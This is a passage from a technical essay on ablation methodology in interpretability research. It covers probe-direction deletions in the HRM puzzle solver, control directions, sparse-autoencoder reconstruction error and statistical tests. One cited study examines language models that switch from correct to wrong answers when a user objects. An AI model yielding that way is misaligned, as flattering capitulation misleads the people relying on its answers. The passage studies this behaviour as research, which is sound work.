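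Finally, the direction may never have carried much information. The correctness probe is barely more accurate than always answering "correct", according to the estimate in the previous section. If that estimate holds for the probe's own cells, deleting the probe's direction is little different from deleting a random one. The unstable maze directions, such as the one for dead ends, have a similar problem.

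This lack of information seems the most likely explanation for the null result with the correctness direction. The violation probes may well beat their base rate, and the published numbers don't favour any of the four explanations in their case. Refitting the probe right after the deletion would show whether the violations were still readable. If they weren't, a second probe a step later would show whether HRM had restored the information. Neither test requires retraining HRM.

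Rodrigues and Kang trained a second version of HRM from scratch, passing the error signal back through all the updates within a step. Deleting sparse-autoencoder features damaged this version far more than a network trained in the usual way, so it would have been worth repeating the probe-direction deletion on it. But they have no probe-direction results for this version, because the corresponding rows of their data contain no samples.

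### What Rodrigues and Kang conclude

Rodrigues and Kang write that the probe directions are "not causally privileged", meaning that HRM depends on them no more than on random directions, and that a successful probe doesn't by itself identify the directions on which the computation depends. If the experiment was sensitive enough, this conclusion is fair and holds under all four explanations. They don't conclude that HRM ignores the constraints. Their conclusion is about directions, and a network can use a variable without depending on the one direction that a probe found.

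Rodrigues and Kang also suggest a reason for the result. HRM reuses a single vector of 512 numbers per cell at every step, and that vector has to hold the puzzle's fixed features, information about constraints and the developing solution. Storing all of this in one vector might favour a code that spreads each fact over many overlapping directions. They present this as an open hypothesis, and it would fit well with the possibility that deleting the probe direction left the information in place.

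The paper's wording is stronger elsewhere. Its closing discussion says that the probe directions have no measurable causal effect, and the abstract of the conference version says it will explain why standard interpretability tools "fail to understand HRM". The probing result doesn't support claims this strong, because deleting one direction is the simplest deletion method available, and its failure doesn't show that a more thorough deletion would also fail.

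### A deletion that ruined performance

Researchers have also reported the opposite result in a small transformer trained on strings of brackets. The strings come from counter languages, so called because a program can check a string by counting. In the simplest, every opening bracket needs a later closing bracket. Others mix several kinds of bracket, and each kind has to balance separately, so "( [ ) ]" is valid. A program that checks these strings keeps a separate depth, or number of open brackets, for each kind.

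Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained transformers on these languages and found that probes could read the depths, but did not claim that the transformers use them. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether they do. Singh's transformer has one layer and activations of 64 numbers. At each position it predicts which brackets may come next, and after training it made no errors on held-out validation strings.

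Because the depth can take several values, Singh's probe has a separate vector for each one. Singh used singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, to find the one direction that best summarises these vectors, and then deleted it with an adjustable strength α between 0 and 1:

h′ = h − α(w·h)w

At α = 1, this is the formula Rodrigues and Kang used. In the main experiment, with six kinds of bracket, the share of strings that the transformer predicted correctly from beginning to end fell to near 0%. Deleting random directions had no effect.

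The collapse is less surprising given what the transformer has to predict. A closing round bracket may come next exactly when the depth for round brackets is above zero, so the correct prediction follows almost directly from the depth. If the deletion leaves the output layer unable to tell a depth of zero from a larger one, it makes the same prediction about the closing round bracket at every position. But almost any string with round brackets has some positions where that bracket is allowed and others where it isn't, so the transformer makes at least one mistake. The share of perfect strings can therefore fall to nearly zero while many single positions stay correct. Singh did find a smaller drop in accuracy per position.

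Where the deletion happens matters even more, because Singh altered the activation after the transformer had finished computing and passed the result only through the output layer. No later layer could rebuild what was missing. The experiment is good evidence that the output layer relies on this direction, but it can't show whether the transformer uses the depth to compute anything else. Singh suggests intervening in the middle of the network as a natural next step.

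Singh also takes the sharp collapse as a sign that no other encoding of the depth compensates for the deletion. This follows only for encodings that the output layer already reads. The activation could contain another copy of the depth, but a fixed output layer could not switch to it.

The nearest equivalent in HRM would be to delete the directions for a cell's digit from z_H just before the output layer. Accuracy would probably collapse there too, because the output layer has no other source for the digits. We would learn little from this about how HRM finds those digits, or whether it checks them against the rules while solving the puzzle.

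## Control directions and other comparison ablations

Deleting a direction removes whatever it encoded, but it also moves the activation, which can itself lower accuracy. Researchers therefore run a control ablation that moves the activation in a comparable way but leaves the variable under test in place. The difference between the two drops in accuracy is the evidence about the variable.

The control should match the real deletion in everything except its relation to that variable. It should remove the same number of dimensions and about the same amount of the activation, at the same place in the network and the same steps, on the same puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang matched the number of dimensions but don't report how much of the activation each deletion removed, and deleting a random direction in a 512-dimensional space removes very little.

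### What a random direction removes

To draw a random direction in 512 dimensions, take 512 independent numbers from a normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This procedure favours no axis. The squares of the 512 components of a random direction r add up to 1, so for any fixed direction u of length 1

E[(r·u)²] = 1/512

where E stands for the average over many draws. The product r·u is also the cosine between the two directions. In this many dimensions it is very nearly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. A normal variable centred on zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, so

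E|r·u| ≈ √(2/(π·512)) ≈ 0.035

This is the chance level for cosines discussed earlier for HRM's probes. A random direction therefore almost never deletes the variable by accident, so it can serve as a control.

The same average tells us how much a random direction deletes of everything else. The variance along a direction measures how much the component along it differs between inputs. Split the total variance of the activations among 512 uncorrelated axes at right angles to each other (the principal components) u₁, …, u₅₁₂, with variances λ₁, …, λ₅₁₂. The variance along r is the sum of the terms λᵢ(r·uᵢ)², and each square averages 1/512, so

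E[variance along r] = (λ₁ + … + λ₅₁₂)/512

In a 512-dimensional activation space, a random direction carries on average 1/512, or about 0.2%, of the total variance, however the activations are distributed. Removing it would barely affect most networks' performance. HRM did about as well without its probe directions as without random ones, which shows only that both deletions had almost no effect.

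### When the probe direction carries more, or less

Suppose a probe direction carries 4% of the variance, twenty times the average for a random direction. If deleting it ruins the network's performance, the cause may be the amount of variance removed. Deleting a random direction can't rule this out, because it removes far less variance on average. Singh's bracket experiment has this weakness. Its activations have 64 dimensions, so a random direction carries 1/64 of the variance on average, and the depth direction may well carry much more.

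A null result is hard to interpret if the probe direction carries no more variance than a random one, because deleting it barely changes the activation and accuracy may survive for that reason alone. Probes can end up with such directions because researchers often divide each entry of the activation by its standard deviation before training. To use the probe on the original activation, they have to divide each weight by the same standard deviation. If the probe relied equally on two entries and one varies a tenth as much as the other, that entry gets ten times the weight, which turns the direction toward entries with little variance.

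Jiang checked for this by comparing the variance along each probe direction, which the paper calls its energy, with the variance along random directions. Most probe directions had tens of times as much. In a Mamba language model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer) that Jiang had fine-tuned to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Deleting this direction reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 0.02%, but deleting a much larger set of directions removed most of that accuracy. Jiang therefore doesn't interpret the result of deleting a single direction if its energy is less than three times that of a random one. The factor of three is a convention, but every report of a null result should include a check like this.

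Nobody has published the ratio for HRM, but there is some reason to expect it to be high. Rodrigues and Kang averaged z_H over all the cells of a grid and found that two axes account for 57% of the variance in these averages. These axes also separate solved puzzles from failed ones, so the direction of a violation probe that partly detects failing grids would lie partly along them and carry far more than 0.2% of the variance. The probe ablation would then have removed more variance than the random one, and its null result would be stronger than the comparison suggests. But the probe directions also contain considerable error, which may lie along axes with little variance and so lower the ratio. Computing the ratio requires only stored activations and the probe weights.

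### Matching the energy

An energy-matched control is a random direction that carries about as much variance as the probe direction. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions for each probe and kept the 200 closest in variance, aiming for a match within 20%. On bracket sequences, deleting the probe direction reduced the small networks' accuracy above chance by close to a third. Deleting the energy-matched directions caused a reduction of at most 0.4% across all the networks and tasks.

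These controls were probably weaker than the name suggests. Even if all the variance lay along a single axis, which is the most favourable case for finding high-energy directions by chance, only about 2% of random directions would carry more than 5.4 times the average. That is 200 out of 10,000. For a probe direction with twenty times the average, most of the 200 closest candidates would therefore fall far short, and Jiang did widen the 20% band whenever fewer than 200 directions fitted. It is safer to construct the control. Take a principal component u with high variance and another, v, with low variance, neither of them close to the probe direction, and combine them as

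r = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

The variance along r is cos²θ·λ_u + sin²θ·λ_v, so some angle θ gives any value in between.

Activations can still have very different averages along two directions with equal variance. The projection formula removes the average too, so deleting one direction can move the activation farther than deleting the other.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, avoid this by matching the size of the change on every input. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output x with its mean x̄, which amounts to adding the vector Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, they added Δ with its entries in shuffled order. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but has lost its relation to what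 the block computed. The same idea works for a single direction. In place of z − (z·w)w, the control is

z′ = z − (z·w)r

with a random r at right angles to w. Every activation then moves exactly as far as in the real deletion, but its component along w stays as it was.

In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes did almost the same damage, lowering accuracy by 0.016 points more when averaged over blocks. Without this control, a ranking of the blocks by accuracy loss could be mistaken for a ranking of how much their computations matter, when it mostly reflects their position. A disturbance of the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. A control therefore has to act at the same place as the ablation, and in HRM also at the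 same step, because zeroing z_H does far more damage late in a run than early.

Kousar and Zia also ran their control on two classifiers without Mamba blocks, to check that it doesn't always match the real ablation. The two differed by up to 8.7 points for a single layer, but not all of the differences show that the layer's content matters. In the first layer of one classifier, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can put large values into entries that are normally small, which may harm a network more than losing the information. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries avoids this problem, but leaves about half of the entries exactly as they are in the real ablation.

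If an experiment deletes one probe direction at all 16 of HRM's steps, its control should delete one random direction at all 16 steps. A fresh random direction at each step would probably do less damage. When Kousar and Zia disturbed all six attention blocks of the smallest model at once, accuracy fell by 4.2 points if each block had its own shuffle and by 7.8 if blocks in the same stage shared one, because similar changes add up in the residual stream. Removing the blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points.

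### Matching the number of dimensions

Researchers who delete many directions at once should compare the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. Jiang trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this for up to 100 directions in networks with activations of 128 numbers. The table gives the accuracy lost as a share of accuracy above chance. The LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network.

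| Task and network | 32 probe directions | 32 random | All probe directions found | Equally many random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, transformer | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 56% | 3% | 70% | 31% |
| Bracket depth, LSTM | 57% | 28% | 86% | 63% |
| Odd or even, transformer | 52% | 0% | 95% | 0.1% |

The 93% loss for the bracket transformer is less decisive than it looks, because deleting a random subspace of the same size already causes a 59% loss. The contrast is much clearer at 32 directions, although the loss is smaller, so Jiang compares networks at that size on this task. In the odd-or-even task, deleting a random subspace of about three quarters of the dimensions has no effect, presumably because the network can still recover a single yes-or-no fact from the remaining quarter. Nobody can know in advance how much damage a random deletion will do, so the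 control has to be run for each network and task.

Deleting a random direction sometimes does more damage than deleting the probe direction. In the larger Mamba model trained on odd or even, deleting the probe direction did no more damage than deleting a random one in 22 of 24 layers. If a paper reported only the drop in performance from deleting the probe direction in one of these layers, a reader might easily mistake general damage for a small effect of the variable.

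### One random draw or many

Random directions differ from one another, particularly when a few axes hold most of the variance. A single draw may happen to be harmless or harmful. Jiang drew 500 random directions for the main comparison and counted the number n that did at least as much damage as the probe direction. The formula

p = (n + 1)/(500 + 1)

then gives the probability of a result this extreme if the probe direction were just another random one. The smallest possible value is 1/501, or about 0.002. With one random direction it would be 1/2, so a single draw can't establish much, however large the difference looks.

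In an experiment on story writing, the random control direction also had an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a language model's story would change a relationship between characters. They then added the probe direction to the model's activations, subtracted it, or added one fixed random direction at right angles to it, and had the model write 100 stories in each condition. At a strength of 16 standard deviations of the probe component, adding the probe direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, subtracting it lowered the share by 24, and adding the random direction also lowered it.

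With only one random direction, we can't tell whether adding any vector of this size makes stories less social or whether this particular vector did. If any large vector has this effect, the probe direction accounts for less than 24 points of the fall and more than 17 points of the rise. Testing a few more random directions would have separated the two explanations. It also helps to compare adding and subtracting the same direction. In a second language model, both lowered the share of social stories and many of the stories degenerated, which suggests general damage.

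Kousar and Zia show how misleading a single shuffled control can be. For the first block of one classifier, the real ablation differed from one shuffled control by 1.65 points. With ten shuffles, the difference was 0.32 points.

### Directions that come from a probe

Unlike a probe direction, a random direction is not trained, so a stricter control is the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels with the same activations, settings and amount of data. Deleting this direction shows what effect the training procedure alone would produce. Jiang trained such probes but used them to judge accuracy and did not delete their directions.

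Shuffled-label directions tend to carry even less variance than random ones. A large weight along an axis where the activations hardly vary barely changes the probe's predictions, so training does little to keep meaningless weights small there. For example, if the activations have variances of 9 and 1 along two axes, a random direction carries a variance of 5 on average. A direction fitted to meaningless labels carries about 3, if the fit is close to ordinary least squares and nothing penalises large weights. Real probes contain the same kind of error, which by the earlier estimate makes up nearly 30% of the squared length of HRM's violation directions. The shuffled-label control therefore imitates a probe's error well but its signal poorly, so it should be used alongside an energy-matched control.

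For HRM, researchers could again shuffle the violation labels within each draft. If deleting the direction fitted to the shuffled labels did as much damage as deleting the real violation direction, the damage would come from removing what HRM represents about the draft as a whole, and the experiment would give no evidence that HRM uses the violations in particular cells.

Another possible control is to delete the direction of a different real variable, which shows whether deleting any meaningful information would have had the same effect. The choice of variable matters. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions for three reasons a language model might decline to answer a question: it is ambiguous, it goes beyond the model's knowledge, or it asks for something harmful. Adding the direction for one reason also changed how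 often the model declined for the others, while adding random vectors had no effect. If the researchers had used one of these directions as a control for another, the comparison would have understated the real effect.

HRM's column-violation direction would fail as a control for its row-violation direction because the two have a cosine of about 0.95, so deleting one removes about 90% of the squared length of the other. The direction for whether a cell is a clue would be a better control. Its cosine with the violation directions is only 0.16 to 0.18, and probes read clues almost perfectly, so deleting it removes real information. The Sudoku transformer has more natural controls, since "7 stands in column 5" is the same kind of fact as "7 stands in column 4" but the rules tie it to different cells. If deleting each direction disturbed the network's predictions mainly in the column that direction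 describes, neither general damage nor the training of the probes could easily explain the result.

### HRM's sparse-autoencoder features

Rodrigues and Kang ran a second comparison with random deletions, this time on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation z as a sum over a learned dictionary:

ẑ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₂₀₄₈d₂₀₄₈

Each dᵢ is a fixed vector in HRM's activation space, b is a constant vector, and the SAE computes the numbers fᵢ from z. Training makes ẑ resemble z and keeps most of the fᵢ at or near zero for any one input. To delete k features, Rodrigues and Kang set their fᵢ to zero and replaced the original activation in HRM with the resulting sum. They did this for the k features with the largest activations and for k random features. If HRM's performance depended mostly on a few features, deleting the top features should reduce it more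 than deleting random ones.

| Network and test | Measure | Top 50 features | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, 300 Sudokus | correct cells | −3.63 | about −3.4 |
| HRM, 300 mazes | valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| HRM fine-tuned on ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles about transforming coloured grids), 150 puzzles | correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| HRM retrained in the usual way, 200 Sudokus | correct cells | −1.59 | −1.37 |
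| HRM retrained with the error signal passing through all updates within a step, 200 Sudokus | correct cells | −29.64 | −29.63 |

All values are changes in percentage points from a run without intervention. None of the differences between top and random features is statistically significant, though that alone doesn't show that their effects are equal. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is distributed across its activations and doesn't depend on a compact set of features.

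They chose the features by size, so their experiment doesn't test constraint variables. They did look for features that track a single fact about a cell, but found none. For example, the feature most correlated with box violations (0.41) is almost as correlated with another fact (0.40).

### Does reconstruction error explain the match?

The SAE's output is only an approximation of the activation. Call the part it fails to reproduce the reconstruction error, e = z − ẑ. After the deletion of a set S of features, HRM receives

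z′ = z − e − (the sum of fᵢdᵢ over the features in S)

HRM therefore loses e whichever features are deleted. The reference run doesn't use the SAE, so any damage from losing e adds equally to the measured effects of the top and random features. If this damage is large, the two measured effects will be close even when the features differ greatly in importance.

The activity of the features makes this explanation more plausible. Rodrigues and Kang counted how often each of the 2,048 features in an SAE was active:

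| How often the feature is active | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Never | 704 |
| Less than 0.1% of the time | 1,095 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 22 |
| 1% to 10% | 65 |
| 10% to 50% | 124 |
| More than 50% | 38 |

The top two rows contain 1,799 features, and deleting a feature that is at zero changes nothing. Fifty features drawn at random from the whole dictionary would include only about six of the other 249. Based on the ranges in the table, between 32 and 108 features are active at a typical moment, so the random deletion would remove one to three active features. Deleting the top 50 should remove far more, at least 19 on average if they include the 38 most frequent features.

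A network whose computation is spread evenly over many features should suffer more from losing nineteen of them than from losing two. Yet the damage is almost the same, which is just what we would expect if most of it came from the reconstruction error. The results for ARC-AGI-2 fit too. There, both deletions improved accuracy, and by practically the same amount, which is odd if the features matter but not if the SAE shifts the activations in the same way each time. The retrained network gives the closest match of all, with a difference of 0.01 points between two drops of almost 30. (It has its own SAE, for which the paper gives no activity counts.)

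The results for other values of k complicate the picture.

| Features deleted | Top features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

The top 50 features include the top 32, so deleting 18 more features would have to have restored 8.5 points of accuracy. The random features show the same jump at 32, so something that affected both deletions must have been different in that run. Reconstruction error alone can't explain the jump, because the same SAE makes the same error on a given activation for every k. Perhaps the run at 32 used a different SAE or setting.

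At 16 features, the top features do 0.95 points more damage than the random ones, a difference very unlikely to be chance. At 50 features, the difference is only 0.21 points. If reconstruction error accounted for most of the 2.13 points and the largest features added some real damage, we would expect the difference at 50 features to be similar to the one at 16, or larger.

The case for reconstruction error is an inference from these published numbers. Rodrigues and Kang describe the control features only as randomly selected. If they drew the controls from the 249 more active features, the two deletions would be more alike, and the match would be better evidence for a distributed computation. They also don't report a run that passes HRM's activations through the SAE without deleting any features.

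Two of their further conclusions depend on that missing run. The first is that SAE features matter more to HRM than probe directions, because deleting the features causes a drop of about 3 points and deleting probe directions causes almost none. Reconstruction error could account for those 3 points, and deleting fifty features also removes many more dimensions than deleting a few probe directions. The second is that the altered training made the features far more important, because the drop grew from about 1.5 points to almost 30. But the SAE may reproduce the altered network's activations less well, or reconstruction errors may reduce that network's performance more.

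Running HRM through the SAE with nothing deleted would measure the damage from e directly. If this alone cost the altered network about 29.6 points, neither set of 50 features would have had a measurable effect. Researchers can also keep the error out of the experiment by subtracting the deleted features from the original activation:

z′ = z − (the sum of fᵢdᵢ over the features in S)

With this formula, deleting inactive features does not change HRM, and any difference between the effects of deleting top features and deleting random ones comes from the features themselves.

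## How large an effect must be, and on which measure

Comparing a deletion with its control means subtracting one drop in performance from another, so the result depends on how the researchers measure performance. In HRM's maze task, the choice of measure decides whether an intervention looks trivial or severe. Rodrigues and Kang set one of the two states to zero at every step on 200 mazes and scored the results in four ways, shown here as changes in percentage points:

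| Measure | z_H set to zero | z_L set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cells in the whole maze | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Correct cells on the path | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Start and goal connected | −26.0 | −7.0 |
| Valid path | −32.5 | −8.5 |

A maze has 900 cells, and most of them are fixed layout that HRM only has to copy. A drop of 0.8 points in cell accuracy is about seven more wrong cells per maze, but one missing cell is enough to break a path. The choice of measure also changes how much more HRM appears to depend on z_H than on z_L. Zeroing z_H does twice as much damage as zeroing z_L if we count cells, and almost four times as much if we count valid paths.

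Cell accuracy can even rank an invalid answer above a valid one, because a maze may have several correct routes and the answer key contains only one. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a Tiny Recursive Model on 1,000 mazes. Its answer matched the key in 78.8% of them but was a valid path in 97.9%. The model got an average of 96.8% of cells right when it found a valid path that differed from the key, and 97.5% in the 21 mazes where its path was invalid.

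### What final answers hide

HRM's output layer produces a logit for every digit in every cell, and scoring the answer uses only the highest one. Suppose that just two digits compete for a cell, and let L be the correct digit's logit minus its rival's. The correct digit then has probability σ(L). Here is what happens if a deletion lowers L by 3 in two different cells:

| L before | L after | Probability of the correct digit | Answer |
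|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 99.8% → 95.3% | stays right |
| 1 | −2 | 73.1% → 11.9% | becomes wrong |

The change in logits is the same in both cells, but the change in probability is more than ten times larger in the second, and accuracy changes only there. Logit differences are therefore the better measure when a network is confident, because a deletion can halve the top answer's lead without changing any answer. But they also register changes too small to matter for solving puzzles.

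Krishna and colleagues' Sudoku results show how much can be missed by scoring only final answers. One version of their model solved 531 of 1,000 hard Sudokus. They also kept the k digits with the highest logits for each empty cell and used a backtracking program to search for a valid grid that used only those digits.

| Digits kept per cell | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 531 |
| 2 | 533 |
| 3 | 537 |
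| 4 | 754 |
| 9 (the model rules out nothing) | 1,000 |

With the model's top four digits for each empty cell, the program recovered 223 of the 469 failed grids, so the correct digit was among those four in every empty cell of these grids. They count the same under whole-puzzle accuracy as grids where the model gave the correct digit almost no chance.

The figure of 223 may be somewhat inflated, because Krishna and colleagues chose k = 4 on the same puzzles. Recovery also doesn't mean the model had nearly solved the puzzle. If the clues leave a cell with at most four candidates, a network that only ranked those candidates above the other digits would always have the correct one in its top four. That ranking would still reflect the constraints, so it is worth measuring after a deletion. A network could start ranking ruled-out digits higher long before its final answers got worse.

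Scoring at a fixed step also hides delays. When Krishna and colleagues ran another version of the model past its usual 16 steps, the share of puzzles it had solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% by step 512. If HRM behaves similarly, a deletion that only slowed it down could look like one that made it fail. Running HRM for longer and recording the step at which it first solves each puzzle would distinguish the two cases.

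### Measures that bear on the rules

Cell accuracy and whole-puzzle accuracy are sensitive to changes at different levels of performance. Two of the networks that Rodrigues and Kang trained on Sudoku for comparison got 49.6% and 60.9% of cells right, but both solved almost no puzzles. Between two training stages of a recurrent transformer, cell accuracy rose only from 76.2% to 81.4%, while the share of solved puzzles rose from 34.4% to 51.4%. A deletion in a network that fails on most puzzles will therefore hardly affect whole-puzzle accuracy, whatever it removes.

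Cell accuracy here covers all 81 cells, including the clues. The hard puzzles that Krishna and colleagues took from the same collection have 55 to 60 empty cells. If HRM still copies the clues correctly on such puzzles, a 1-point drop in accuracy over the whole grid is a drop of about 1.4 points over the empty cells.

Neither measure shows directly whether a deletion affected how HRM handles the rules. Rodrigues and Kang list the total number of rule violations among their measures, but they report their Sudoku ablation results as cell accuracy, and the two can differ greatly. One wrong digit in an otherwise correct grid repeats a digit in its row, column and box, so it breaks three rules. A correct solution to a different Sudoku breaks none of these rules but matches the right answer in only about one cell in nine. When Rodrigues and Kang replace z_H at the last step with the state from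 another puzzle, cell accuracy falls from 78.3% to 11.6%, so HRM's output may be close to a correct solution to a different Sudoku.

The best measure for the violation variables is probably how often HRM revises clashing digits, compared with other digits. If HRM uses these variables, deleting them should lower this rate, but cell accuracy could easily change too little to show the drop. Suppose 10% of cells clash, HRM changes half of those digits at the next step, and one change in five replaces a wrong digit with the correct one. A deletion that halves these changes then lowers the revision rate in clashing cells by 25 percentage points, but cell accuracy by only 0.5 points (10% × 25% × 20%).

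For the Sudoku transformer, the matching measure is a logit difference. If researchers delete "7 stands in column 4", they should check whether the logits for placing a 7 in that column rise relative to those for other digits. The rules imply such a rise in the worked cell from the first section.

### A difference that is not significant

The text of Rodrigues and Kang's paper gives no numbers for deleting the probe directions, so we can't calculate how large an effect that experiment could have missed, but we can for their comparison of sparse-autoencoder features. On 300 Sudokus, deleting the top 50 features lowered cell accuracy by 0.21 points more than deleting 50 random ones (p ≈ 0.22). If the two deletions were equally harmful, a difference at least this large would still appear about 22% of the time.

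Such a p-value is often read as "the two are the same". To see what it does allow, we can work back to the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. A two-sided p of 0.22 corresponds to a difference of 1.23 standard errors:

standard error ≈ 0.21 / 1.23 ≈ 0.17

95% interval ≈ −0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.17 ≈ −0.55 to +0.13

The result therefore excludes a large advantage for the top features, such as 2 points, but not an advantage of half a point, which would be about a seventh of the whole 3.63-point drop. Elsewhere in the paper, Rodrigues and Kang report a difference of 0.23 points and p = 0.43 for what seems to be the same comparison. Those numbers imply a wider interval, from about −0.80 to +0.34.

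To claim that two deletions have equal effects, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a smallest effect of interest, δ, below which a difference wouldn't matter for their question. They then run two tests, one to see whether the data rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, and one to see whether they rule out +δ or higher. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than δ in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

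In the example above, the 90% interval runs from about −0.49 to +0.07. The two deletions narrowly qualify as equivalent with δ = 0.5, but not with δ = 0.4. Researchers have to fix δ beforehand because anyone who chose it after seeing the data could get either answer.

For HRM's violation variables, δ could be based on how much the network improves its draft. Freezing z_H after the first step lowers cell accuracy by 9.1 points, so later changes to z_H add about that much. If all of that improvement depended on the violations, deleting them throughout should lower accuracy by about the same amount. A δ of 0.9 points would then exclude effects that account for less than a tenth of the improvement.

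A test with this δ would need about 100 puzzles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, compared with more than 800 for δ = 0.3. These estimates assume that probe deletions truly have no effect and that their results vary from puzzle to puzzle as much as the difference between the two SAE deletions did. That difference had a standard deviation of about 3 points, calculated from its standard error of 0.17 on 300 puzzles.

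### Fixed thresholds

Some researchers instead require an effect to exceed a fixed multiple of the control. Jiang deleted single directions in each layer of pretrained language models and tested whether the resulting drop was at least three times the drop from deleting a random direction in the same layer. In the transformer Pythia, fine-tuned to track bracket depth, the largest drop was 30.2 points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In the Mamba model fine-tuned to distinguish odd from even, no layer met this threshold.

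The argument for such a rule is that, with enough puzzles and random directions, even a difference of a hundredth of a point becomes statistically significant. A fixed multiple filters out such results, and researchers who announce it in advance can't adjust it to suit the outcome.

A ratio works poorly when effects are very small or very large. If a random direction causes a drop of 0.001 points, a drop of 0.003 passes. If random deletion removes 40% of the accuracy above chance, the rule requires a loss of 120%, which would mean performing worse than chance. Jiang's largest deletion in the bracket transformer removed 93% of the accuracy above chance, against 59% for a random subspace, so it would fail the rule despite a gap of 34 points. Jiang doesn't apply the rule to these larger deletions.

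Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, set a threshold for the probe rather than for the effect. They asked language models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one, which they call a flip. For each model, they computed a direction that separates flips from cases where the model kept its answer. Before collecting data, they decided that a direction needed an AUC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions to count as usable. They then deleted the direction in three models:

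| Model | AUC | Flips before deletion | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the further a direction is above the threshold, the more likely it is to matter causally. The direction with an AUC of 0.632 was clearly better than chance, yet they say deleting it "moves nothing".

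The intervals don't support that description of the smallest model. Its interval includes −4.8 points, the effect that counts as real in the 7-billion model. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the intervals, is also about 2.7, so there is no good evidence that the deletions had different effects. However, the smaller model's interval does exclude an effect of the same proportional size. A drop of 4.8 points is 27% of the larger model's flips, and 27% of the smaller model's flips would be 6.5 points, just outside its interval.

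The Llama null is much more convincing, since its interval excludes −4.8. But the Llama direction was one of two that passed the AUC threshold of 0.70, and only the other had an effect, so passing predicted little. The idea that the margin above 0.70 matters rests on the same three results, from models that also differ in size and family. Deleting the direction from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where its AUC is 0.720, would test that idea, and Aamir and Bin Adil predict no effect there. Their plan required this deletion, but they postponed it because of the cost.

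An AUC threshold of 0.70 is also easier to pass by chance when researchers choose the best of many directions than when they test only one. In the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, the best of 336 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) reached 0.742. When the labels were shuffled, the best head still scored at least that high in about 5% of trials.

Fixed thresholds help researchers decide which directions to study further. The interval estimate of the effect is more informative for judging whether a network uses a variable, and it requires only one threshold, δ, in the units of the outcome.

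### Many comparisons

With six Sudoku variables, two states and 16 steps, Rodrigues and Kang could make 192 different single-step deletions. If none had an effect, about ten would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Jiang corrected for this in the eight main tests with the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

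The correction also sets a minimum number of random directions. With 500 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, which is below 0.05/m only when m, the number of tests, is 25 or less. A study that deleted all 243 substructure variables in the Sudoku transformer would need at least 4,859 random directions for its smallest possible p-value to pass the first comparison.

Aamir and Bin Adil used another correction when they searched up to 1,920 attention heads for the best one. They shuffled the labels, scored every head, and recorded the highest score, repeating this 200 times. Their threshold was the value that 95% of these highest scores stayed below. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the threshold was 0.821, and the best head scored 0.840 with the real labels. The same method would suit anyone who picks the layer or step where a deletion does the most damage.

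Corrections for multiple comparisons protect against false discoveries, but they make a null result easier to get. If researchers want to show that none of HRM's probe directions matters, a stricter significance level helps their case by making borderline effects "not significant". Equivalence tests avoid this problem. Researchers can claim that every direction has an effect smaller than δ only if each direction passes its own test, so they need no further correction.

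### Cells, puzzles and trained networks

The standard error of a probe's accuracy depends on the number of independent observations. Rodrigues and Kang tested their Sudoku probes on 8,100 cells, exactly the number in 100 full grids. If the cells do come from 100 grids, they are far from independent, because a solved grid has no violations and a failed one may have dozens. For the row probe's accuracy of 88.3%, the standard error would then lie between about 0.4 points, which assumes independent cells, and 3.2 points, which assumes the probe is either right about every cell in a grid or wrong about all of them.

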